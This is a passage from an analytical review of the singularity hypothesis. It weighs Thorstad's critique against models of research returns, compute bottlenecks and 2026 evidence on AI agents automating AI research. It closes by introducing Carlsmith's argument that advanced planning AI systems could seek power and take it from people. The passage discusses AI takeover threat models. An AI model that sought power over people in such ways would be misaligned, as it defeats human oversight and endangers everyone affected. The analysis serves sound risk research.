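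In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers responds to 26 commentaries and expresses mild disappointment that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, since the prospects for a full singularity may largely depend on it. He also reports a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who argued that a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit what better teaching can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody needs evidence that AI design is different from teaching.

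### Bostrom's evidence for low recalcitrance

Bostrom offers more evidence than Chalmers, and Thorstad sorts it into three groups. The largest consists of plausible developments that Thorstad thinks Bostrom over-interprets. Engineers who had copied a human brain in software could probably make some quick improvements to it. An AI system could absorb the contents of a huge library, or run on more and faster computers. Thorstad accepts all of this but sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence, since humanity already has huge libraries such as the Library of Congress.

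In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, members of an online reading group give another reason for doubt. They argue that developers would exploit such easy gains on the way to human-level AI, leaving few for afterwards. This has largely happened with reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet's text long before those models could match people at most intellectual work.

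The arguments in Thorstad's next group restate the hypothesis. Bostrom suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might improve suddenly once its general reasoning became good enough to work on its own design. Both are possible, but Thorstad finds no evidence in Bostrom's book that either is likely.

Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom misreads history. Bostrom says doubling every 18 months would be roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. If constant effort produced this doubling, the 1/I assumption follows. Thorstad argues that effort was not constant, because the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts also don't measure intelligence. They rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but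 few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The 18-month figure is unsupported, though in Bostrom's defence, the passage begins with "suppose" and he says that the scenarios are "intended for illustration only". He also concedes that nobody yet knows much about how recalcitrance would behave near human level.

Thorstad's two corrections have very different effects on the model. The rise in effort alone changes the result little, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, not for one more doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, which is close to the 1/I pattern.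 If recalcitrance followed this trend exactly, the thousandfold increase in the first row of the table would take about 15 months instead of 12.

The correction about intelligence can change the result much more. On the same figures, recalcitrance has been rising if each doubling of transistors makes a system less than about 14% more intelligent. Thorstad thinks that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware, which may well be true. But the model also assumes that a system's contribution to research is proportional to I, so intelligence has to be measured here by research ability. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is any more intelligent. Ord describes recent models that measure AI in roughly this way, by how efficiently it uses computing power. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the models show growth in the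 supply of research work but not in intelligence. Thorstad's objection largely doesn't apply to these models, but anyone who uses them still has to explain how all that work would produce a superintelligence.

### How much evidence the hypothesis needs

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as an implausible one, meaning that it has a low prior probability (its probability before considering the specific evidence). Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely to appear if the singularity hypothesis is true as if it is false. That evidence should raise a prior probability of 1% to about 9%, and one of 20% to about 71%.

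It is hard to say what the prior should be. Thorstad bases it on how unusual the predicted growth is. This is reasonable for sustained hyperbolic growth, since very few quantities have grown that way for long. It is less convincing for exponential growth, which Thorstad also calls extraordinary, because transistor counts grew exponentially for fifty years. Past trends may also be a poor guide to a process in which research produces more researchers. Population growth, one of the few precedents with a similar feedback loop, was hyperbolic for a very long time. More people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people.

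A reader could also count the same consideration twice. Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism, including the demand for extraordinary evidence and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. If a reader's prior is low because growth usually runs into such obstacles, the prior already accounts for much of their effect. Only evidence that the obstacles are especially severe for AI should lower the probability further.

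The prior depends on how strong the hypothesis is, because a claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it. Someone might reasonably give a probability of 40% to a tenfold increase within five years of human-level AI, 15% to a hundredfold increase and 5% to a thousandfold increase. The weak hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity* is much easier to believe than growth that continues until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Thorstad accepts the general point, and says that some weaker economic claims about AI and growth are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration. The demand for extraordinary evidence therefore applies fully only to arguments for risk that need the strong version.

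Chalmers divides the burden of proof differently. He requires proponents to argue that nothing will block an explosion, and opponents to say which obstacle will. Thorstad meets this demand by naming several. Whether they are severe enough to block an explosion is an empirical question that the burden of proof cannot settle.

Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 draft and "undersupported" in that of the 2024 article. An implausible claim is probably false, whereas an undersupported one lacks sufficient evidence so far, and its probability could be 3% or 30%. Thorstad still recommends low credence in the article, but that advice relies on the low prior as well as on the gaps in Bostrom's and Chalmers's arguments. A reader who accepts Thorstad's criticism of those arguments but not the prior has good reason to reject a probability of 90% for the singularity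 hypothesis, but much less reason to choose 1% over 10%.

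## Whether improving AI gets harder with each advance

Critics name several obstacles, and the rising difficulty of finding good ideas has the most data behind it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier, so a catch that once took minutes takes days or weeks. Many economists think that most research eventually gets harder in this way. They measure the change by research productivity, the progress made with a fixed amount of research effort.

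Thorstad gives three examples of falling research productivity. The pharmaceutical industry won more than forty US drug approvals per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the research needed to sustain Moore's law had risen eighteenfold.

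The drug figures probably overstate how much harder progress has become, since approvals also depend on how much testing regulators require. The semiconductor figure is the most relevant to AI, which runs on chips.

Thorstad holds that AI researchers would also find new discoveries increasingly hard to make, because the difficulty comes mainly from the problems rather than from who works on them. Any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first, so those would already be gone when AI researchers took over. Thorstad does see "a sliver of truth" in the objection that AI researchers might not have the same trouble as human ones. As a field grows, people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, and AI systems are very good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge. But even a small decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

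This is a good argument that research productivity will fall. Several modellers who take an intelligence explosion seriously agree, and Thorstad notes that Davidson's 2021 model already includes the effect. But the argument leaves out the amount of research being done. Unlike better crops, better AI can do more of the research itself, so total progress could increase for a long time even as each unit of research produced less.

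### Falling productivity against growing effort

Economists usually combine the two effects in a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In a version for AI software, it is:

dS/dt = k × S^(1−b) × R^a

S is the quality of the software, measured by how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of S divides the percentage improvement from a fixed research effort by 2^b. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if a is 1, but increases it by less if a is below 1, because researchers hinder each other's work.

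Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(a−b), which rises over time if the returns parameter r, defined as a/b, is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1. Software quality doubles about twice each time cumulative research doubles if r is 2, but only once for every two doublings of research if r is 0.5.

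So falling productivity does not rule out acceleration. If a is 1, productivity has to halve with every doubling of S to cancel out the growing number of AI researchers. In the semiconductor industry, it fell much more slowly. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity is roughly 13% per doubling. Dividing those 21 doublings of output by about four doublings of research effort gives an r of about 5. By this measure, a self-improving process would explode even in Thorstad's example of a field where ideas became much harder to find. Transistor counts may not be a sensible measure of progress, but that objection is separate from the claim that ideas get harder to find.

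Bloom and colleagues get a very different result for the economy as a whole, putting b at about 3.1 on the assumption that a is 1. At that value, research productivity falls by 88% with each doubling of output per worker and machine. If AI software were like this and its first doubling took one year, ten doublings would take more than 600,000 years.

Values of r close to 1 have much milder effects. The table shows how long it takes software quality to double ten times, or increase about a thousandfold, if the first doubling takes a year.

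| r | Ten doublings if b = 1 | Ten doublings if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 14 years |

With b at 1 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. With r at 0.8, each takes about 15% longer, and the tenth takes nearly three and a half years. Only the top row describes an intelligence explosion, but the bottom row still shows a thousandfold improvement within two decades, if the model holds that long. With a smaller b, the growth rate changes more slowly in either direction, so the rows are closer together.

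How much this objection affects a risk estimate depends on the scenario behind the estimate. For a single project to take over the world within months, r must be well above 1 or the first doubling must be very fast, but society could have less than a generation to adapt even if r is 0.8. Anyone arguing for either scenario still has to explain what AI could do with a thousandfold gain in software quality, which is not the same as a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

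### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure r in several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate the effect of each new version. They measured output by how much less computing a newer version needs to match an older one, and research effort by the number of tests completed each day on proposed changes. They fitted a version of the model that includes random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a neural network.

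For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian inference, starting with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and narrowing it with a single observation.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth of output divided by growth of effort |
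|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The chess interval is an approximation based on the standard error of 0.15. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints.

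Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate is poorly supported. Erdil and colleagues took another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress on SAT problems, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a doubling time for the software.

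The figures for these fields also measure different things. The computer vision figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a system needs. Neither directly measures how many more AI researchers a given set of computers could run, which is the quantity the model requires.

Chess has better data, but Stockfish's developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which would bias estimates of how useful testing is, either up or down. Tests also need computing power, so an r based on the number of tests may be a poor guide to what more researchers could achieve with the same computers. If we take the chess results at face value, a is 0.39 and b is 0.48, and progress slows modestly, with ten doublings taking about 13 years when the first takes one year.

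Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho all worked at the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight and concludes that the data do not strongly support a software singularity, meaning runaway progress from better software alone. Another reason it gives for caution is that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers need more computing power to find better algorithms. The paper still calls it "very plausible" that r exceeds 1 in some kinds of software.

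Erdil and colleagues also cast doubt on some of the evidence for falling productivity. When they reanalysed Bloom's data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014, they got an r of about 0.25, close to Bloom's 0.32. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were only about as useful for separating a from b as three independent observations would be. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on progress. They think a similar criticism applies to the other industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. Such weak data make it hard to defend any exact figure for how quickly good ideas become harder to find, including the r of 5 for chips, though they do not show that good ideas are as easy to find as ever.

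### Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's argument

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use these estimates to defend the strong singularity hypothesis. They reason that if r has been above 1 in fields related to machine learning, AI systems that took over the research could plausibly make growth accelerate. Kirk-Giannini prefers the figures in the last column of the table, calculated by dividing one growth rate by the other, because a poor choice of model seems less likely to distort them.

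Using simple division makes little difference for computer vision or reinforcement learning. It raises r for linear programming from 1.08 to 1.51 and nearly triples it for chess, from below 1 to well above 1. Simple division works best when effort and output have both grown steadily for a long time, which is not the case for Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues recommend against relying on it even when data are scarce, because it assumes the same basic model and has further problems of its own. But their Bayesian results depend on the starting assumptions. They point out that with a single observation, the method tends to attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns, which lowers r. Kirk-Giannini's preference for simple division is therefore defensible for the four fields with little data, but it would be hard to justify for chess, where there are 255 data points and the fuller method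 gives a much lower r.

Another objection is that doubling the number of copies of an AI system does not necessarily double the research they do. Scientists differ in training, background and temperament, and much progress comes from their disagreements, whereas copies of one system have the same blind spots. A company staffed by duplicates of its best engineer might do well with ten but run into trouble with ten thousand. Similarly, giving a language model twice as long to think does not make its answers twice as good.

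Kirk-Giannini replies that the copies could work on different projects in parallel, and could retrain and develop new ideas as human engineers do. A company that keeps hiring also has to accept less and less talented candidates, whereas every copy of the best engineer is as good as the original. These are reasonable points, but they show only that copies have some advantages over new recruits, not that the two effects cancel out.

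Suppose that, in the model, doubling software quality raises useful research effort by a factor of 2^g instead of 2. Growth then accelerates only if g × r exceeds 1. For an r of 1.44, as in computer vision, g must exceed 0.69, which means that doubling the number of AI copies must help at least as much as adding 62% more ordinary researchers. The required increase is 90% for linear programming and 22% for SAT solvers. If the true r is only slightly above 1, even a modest loss from duplication would stop the acceleration. Better software might also make each AI researcher more capable, as well as allowing more copies to run, and g could then be greater than 1, but data on human researchers cannot establish its value.

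### Feedback through hardware and the economy

All of this assumes that the stock of computers stays fixed and AI improves only software. But AI could also help design better chips, and a richer economy could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed into one another. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and from higher output, which pays for more research, is stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

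A draft from January 2026, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives a simple version of the condition:

f_Y + f_S/b_S + f_H/b_H + f_A/(α × b_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one sector: producing goods (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or all other research (A). Each b is the rate at which ideas in that sector become harder to find, and α is labour's share of the economy's output. The draft sets b at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research.

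If AI fully automates software research and does nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, the threshold for explosive growth. If AI also performs 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and α is 0.6, the sum rises to about 1.33. Most of the increase comes from chip research, because of its low b. Using the chess estimate for software lowers the sum to about 1.15, which is still above the threshold. Growth could therefore still be explosive with a software r slightly below 1 if AI also contributes to chip research, although building chips takes longer than copying code.

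With the same values, the model produces an explosion once AI performs about 13% of the tasks in every sector, even if no sector is fully automated. The draft calls this threshold "strikingly low" and attributes it to a strong assumption that enough progress on the automated tasks can make up for a lack of progress on all the others. Many real tasks can't be compensated for in this way, though the NBER version adds that such bottlenecks do not overturn its result if automation spreads fast enough. The condition is much more useful for showing that feedback between sectors can offset diminishing returns than for predicting a date.

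### How strong the feedback is now

AI already does a growing share of AI research, so economists can begin to measure the feedback directly instead of inferring it from chess. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

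They put the current figure at roughly 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a ten-point improvement makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is still below the threshold but has been getting stronger and might reach it soon. This is a rough calculation, and engineers' reports are not a very reliable measure of productivity. But it does show why past diminishing returns in human research cannot settle the matter, since the 9% partly reflects how many research tasks AI can do, and that number is rising.

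Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish skill at AI research from broader abilities. An AI system could become extremely good at making training more efficient while improving much less at running a business or planning a military campaign. Faster improvement in research skill alone would add less to the risk of a takeover than the same speedup in general ability.

Rapid progress is not in itself evidence that the threshold has been passed. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI development with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, or to k in Yudkowsky's reactor. The number is the extra research productivity from an improvement divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next, and below 1 they fade. More money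 or staff can make progress much faster without changing this number. The number could also rise above 1 some time before anyone noticed progress accelerating. Improvements can also spread between companies, so the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if no single company does.

Burtsev's model makes Thorstad's compounding argument more precise. If a field has limited room for improvement, progress eventually becomes hard enough to bring the number back below 1, and the acceleration ends. A new research approach could start another acceleration. Burtsev offers these results as demonstrations of how the process could work, not as forecasts. Nobody knows how much room for improvement AI research has left.

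A temporary acceleration could still be large. In the earlier example with b at 1, suppose that r is 1.2 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.8 because the easier discoveries have run out. The first five doublings take just under four years. The next five also take just under four years, because progress is already fast when r drops. Software quality rises a thousandfold in about 7.7 years, compared with 5.8 years if r had stayed at 1.2 and 20 years if it had been 0.8 throughout. A critic could rule out a rapid thousandfold increase only by showing that r falls early or by a lot, and existing estimates are too imprecise to show either.

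## Bottlenecks and physical limits

More AI researchers might not get more research done, contrary to the assumption in models built on the returns parameter r. If every new idea has to wait for a long experiment on scarce computers, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting. Thorstad calls such an obstacle a bottleneck and argues that a single one is enough to slow growth.

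### The speed-up formula

Thorstad takes the argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that a process takes one unit of time, that AI makes a share p of it s times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The process now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from accelerating only part of a process. If that part originally took a fraction p of the total time, the whole process can become at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, even if the part becomes instantaneous. For example, if the part took nine-tenths of the time, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

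| Share of the process that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and it rules out unlimited acceleration as long as the slow part stays the same. This limit can also end a burst of progress if ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster but never faster than that, and that each doubling of software quality halves the progress from a given amount of research. If the next doubling would have taken a year at the old speed, software becomes ten times better in eleven months, a hundred times better in ten years, and a thousand times better in a hundred years.

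A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a single year, which would easily count as the rapid progress described by the weak singularity hypothesis. Thorstad writes in one place that bottlenecks will "slow" recursive self-improvement, and in another that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. The formula supports the claim about slowing, but the claim about halting also requires the slow part to stay the same size throughout, which the formula gives no reason to expect.

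Suppose the slow tenth is work that only people can do. If AI learns to do half of it, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20, and if AI then learns half of what remains, to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this process in a model of AI research. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Researchers can also avoid a slow step, for instance by skipping an experiment whose result they can predict.

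Aghion, Jones and Jones's model allows a range of outcomes, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. In some, "Baumol effects" keep growth modest despite nearly complete automation, because a few essential tasks resist improvement and hold back everything else. In others, AI that automates research leads to a singularity.

### How much of the research AI can do

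Some of the best evidence on the size of the slow part comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the coding agents its own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. It also reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

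If we suppose that agents finish their successful tasks instantly and people do the rest at the usual pace, these success rates give a rough idea of the speed-up, though they are not the same as p. A project of two-to-four-hour tasks would have gone 1.3 times faster in March and 1.9 times faster in October. A project split equally between monitoring and serving code would go about 2.1 times faster. If agents succeeded at every monitoring task, that would rise only to 2.7, because most of the remaining time goes into the serving code.

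The true speed-up is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and spend time checking the results. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Still, an argument that treats the slow part as fixed fits poorly with a success rate that doubles in seven months. The evaluation group METR sees the same trend in public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Agents may stall at the hardest tasks, such as judging which ideas deserve attention. If they don't, the last few steps of automation will matter most, since the maximum speedup rises from 2 to 10 times as the automated share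 of the work, p, goes from 50% to 90%, and from 10 to 100 times as p goes from 90% to 99%.

OpenAI also found that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. They had more computing power by then too, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power. AI agents compete with these experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that individual researchers can run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

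More AI labour could make up for scarce computing power if it led to smaller or better-chosen experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and research output can keep growing on the same computers as long as labour keeps growing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power limits research output however much labour is added. The speed-up formula is the special case in which σ is 0.5.

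The table shows what happens when a company gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more computing power, assuming the two carry equal weight at the start.

| σ | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times | About 325 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |

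Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58.

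But the largest models also grew much larger over the same period, and an experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without additional experiments.

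The choice between the versions is difficult. The version with the estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and instead it reversed it. The large-experiment version assumes that research computing was always one third of training computing, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, nearly the reverse of the assumed proportions.

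Even the σ estimate of 2.58 is fragile, since it dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, their model allows a software explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. In practice, the difference between 0.89 and 1 may not matter much, because the ceiling on output at 0.89 is about 325 times the original output in the table's example. Whether σ is close to 1 or close to 0 matters far more.

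Work from 2026 has not settled this. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the labour or twice the computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. It concludes from limited data that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

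AI might loosen this bottleneck by getting better at predicting a large model's behavior from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size are enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model but assume it stays constant, so their pessimistic result would not hold if AI became steadily better at it than people are.

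A shortage of computing power could also limit the usefulness of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been making the largest models about 2.5 times as efficient each year, but small ones only 1.5 times. In an extreme case, new algorithms would bring no benefit until a company had bigger computers, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large models because their employers kept buying more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

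### Chips, energy and factories

More chips would ease the shortage, but they take time to make. Thorstad says better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a great deal of energy. Chip design is also approaching physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much power through them. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits that are hard to get around.

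AI's improvement must eventually reach a physical limit, but that limit lowers the risk only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits or scarce resources rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. The complaint applies to Thorstad, who gives no such figure. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power. It is unknown how far beyond that level machines could physically go.

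Hardware constraints are much better evidence about timing. A chip factory takes years to build, so a takeoff lasting a few months would have to rely almost entirely on existing chips. Over a decade or more, companies could build many factories and power stations. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of an economy with AI workers, even delays of a few years between investment and results reduce growth only slightly.

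Politics could cause longer delays. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. People can tighten or relax political limits, unlike physical ones such as the width of an atom.

### Whether algorithms are close to their limits

On existing chips, progress has to come from better algorithms. Thorstad observes that computer scientists and mathematicians have worked on some of these for a very long time, and says that if algorithms are already near their best achievable performance, they can't get much faster. That inference is sound, but a 2026 result casts doubt on the idea that long study is a sign that an algorithm is near its limit.

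Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is among the most common operations in computing and makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI reduced it to 2.25 within a few weeks. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

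Maier reports that in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25, with the value of the exponent formalized in the proof assistant Lean. After 55 years of human effort, a substantial improvement was still possible, and according to this proof the new method has achieved all of it. The episode supports both sides. Thorstad is right that algorithms have limits, and in this case AI reached the limit almost at once. But nobody could have inferred the limit from how long people had been trying, and many researchers had expected it to be 2.

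The new method may not speed up AI training. An exponent describes how the work grows for very large inputs and ignores constant factors. For example, a method that needs a million times n^2.25 operations would beat the ordinary n³ method only when n is above 100 million. A matrix of that size has ten thousand trillion entries, far more than any that AI developers use. Maier says the matrix result would not change practical computing. Real chips also spend much of their time moving data, which a count of multiplications leaves out.

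The record of AI training is a better test of Thorstad's suggestion. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So training methods were far from their limit in 2019, though they may be closer to it now.

Some parts of the process have little room left for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at, until the other parts account for most of the cost. The practical gains from AI-designed algorithms can also be small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, shortened a language model's training by 1%.

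### Which takeoff speeds remain plausible

Bottlenecks make a takeoff lasting hours or days unlikely. Thorstad says it is implausible that every slow process involved in improving hardware will become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and much the same is true of training. If each new generation of AI takes a year to develop, including three months to train the final model, then AI that did all the other work instantly would still produce only four generations a year. A takeoff within days would require huge improvements that didn't need long training runs or large experiments, such as a much better way of using an existing model. Nobody has proved this impossible, but none of the estimates of σ or r gives a reason to expect it.

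A takeoff lasting months is harder to judge. It would have to happen mostly on existing chips, so it depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments. Computing power is not much of an obstacle if σ is 2.58, but AI researchers would soon run out of useful work if σ is close to zero. The data are too weak to justify confidence in either figure, so a forecaster who relies on a takeoff this fast should lower the probability they assign to it without dismissing it.

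Bottlenecks do not rule out a takeoff lasting several years. Even if they permanently limited the speed-up to tenfold, thirty years of research could be done in three. Over decades, companies can also build new chip factories and power stations and complete a long series of training runs.

A longer takeoff would normally shrink the leading project's advantage, which weakens Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. But the bottleneck that slows the leader may slow its rivals even more. If progress depends mainly on experiments, a project with few chips cannot catch up by copying the leader's software or running more AI researchers. A company or government that controls most of the world's computing power could then stay ahead throughout a takeoff lasting years.

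## Carlsmith's six-premise argument without an intelligence explosion

Which project is ahead matters much less if many AI systems, built by different companies, could together take power from people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that there is a risk of this broader kind. Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to state the core worry about misaligned AI while putting less weight than earlier writers had on recursive self-improvement or on one actor dominating the world.

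### The systems and the premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
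- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to further some objective of its own. An APS system can consist of many smaller systems working together, and it does not have to be able to modify itself.

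The table lists Carlsmith's premises about what will happen by 2070, with his original probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
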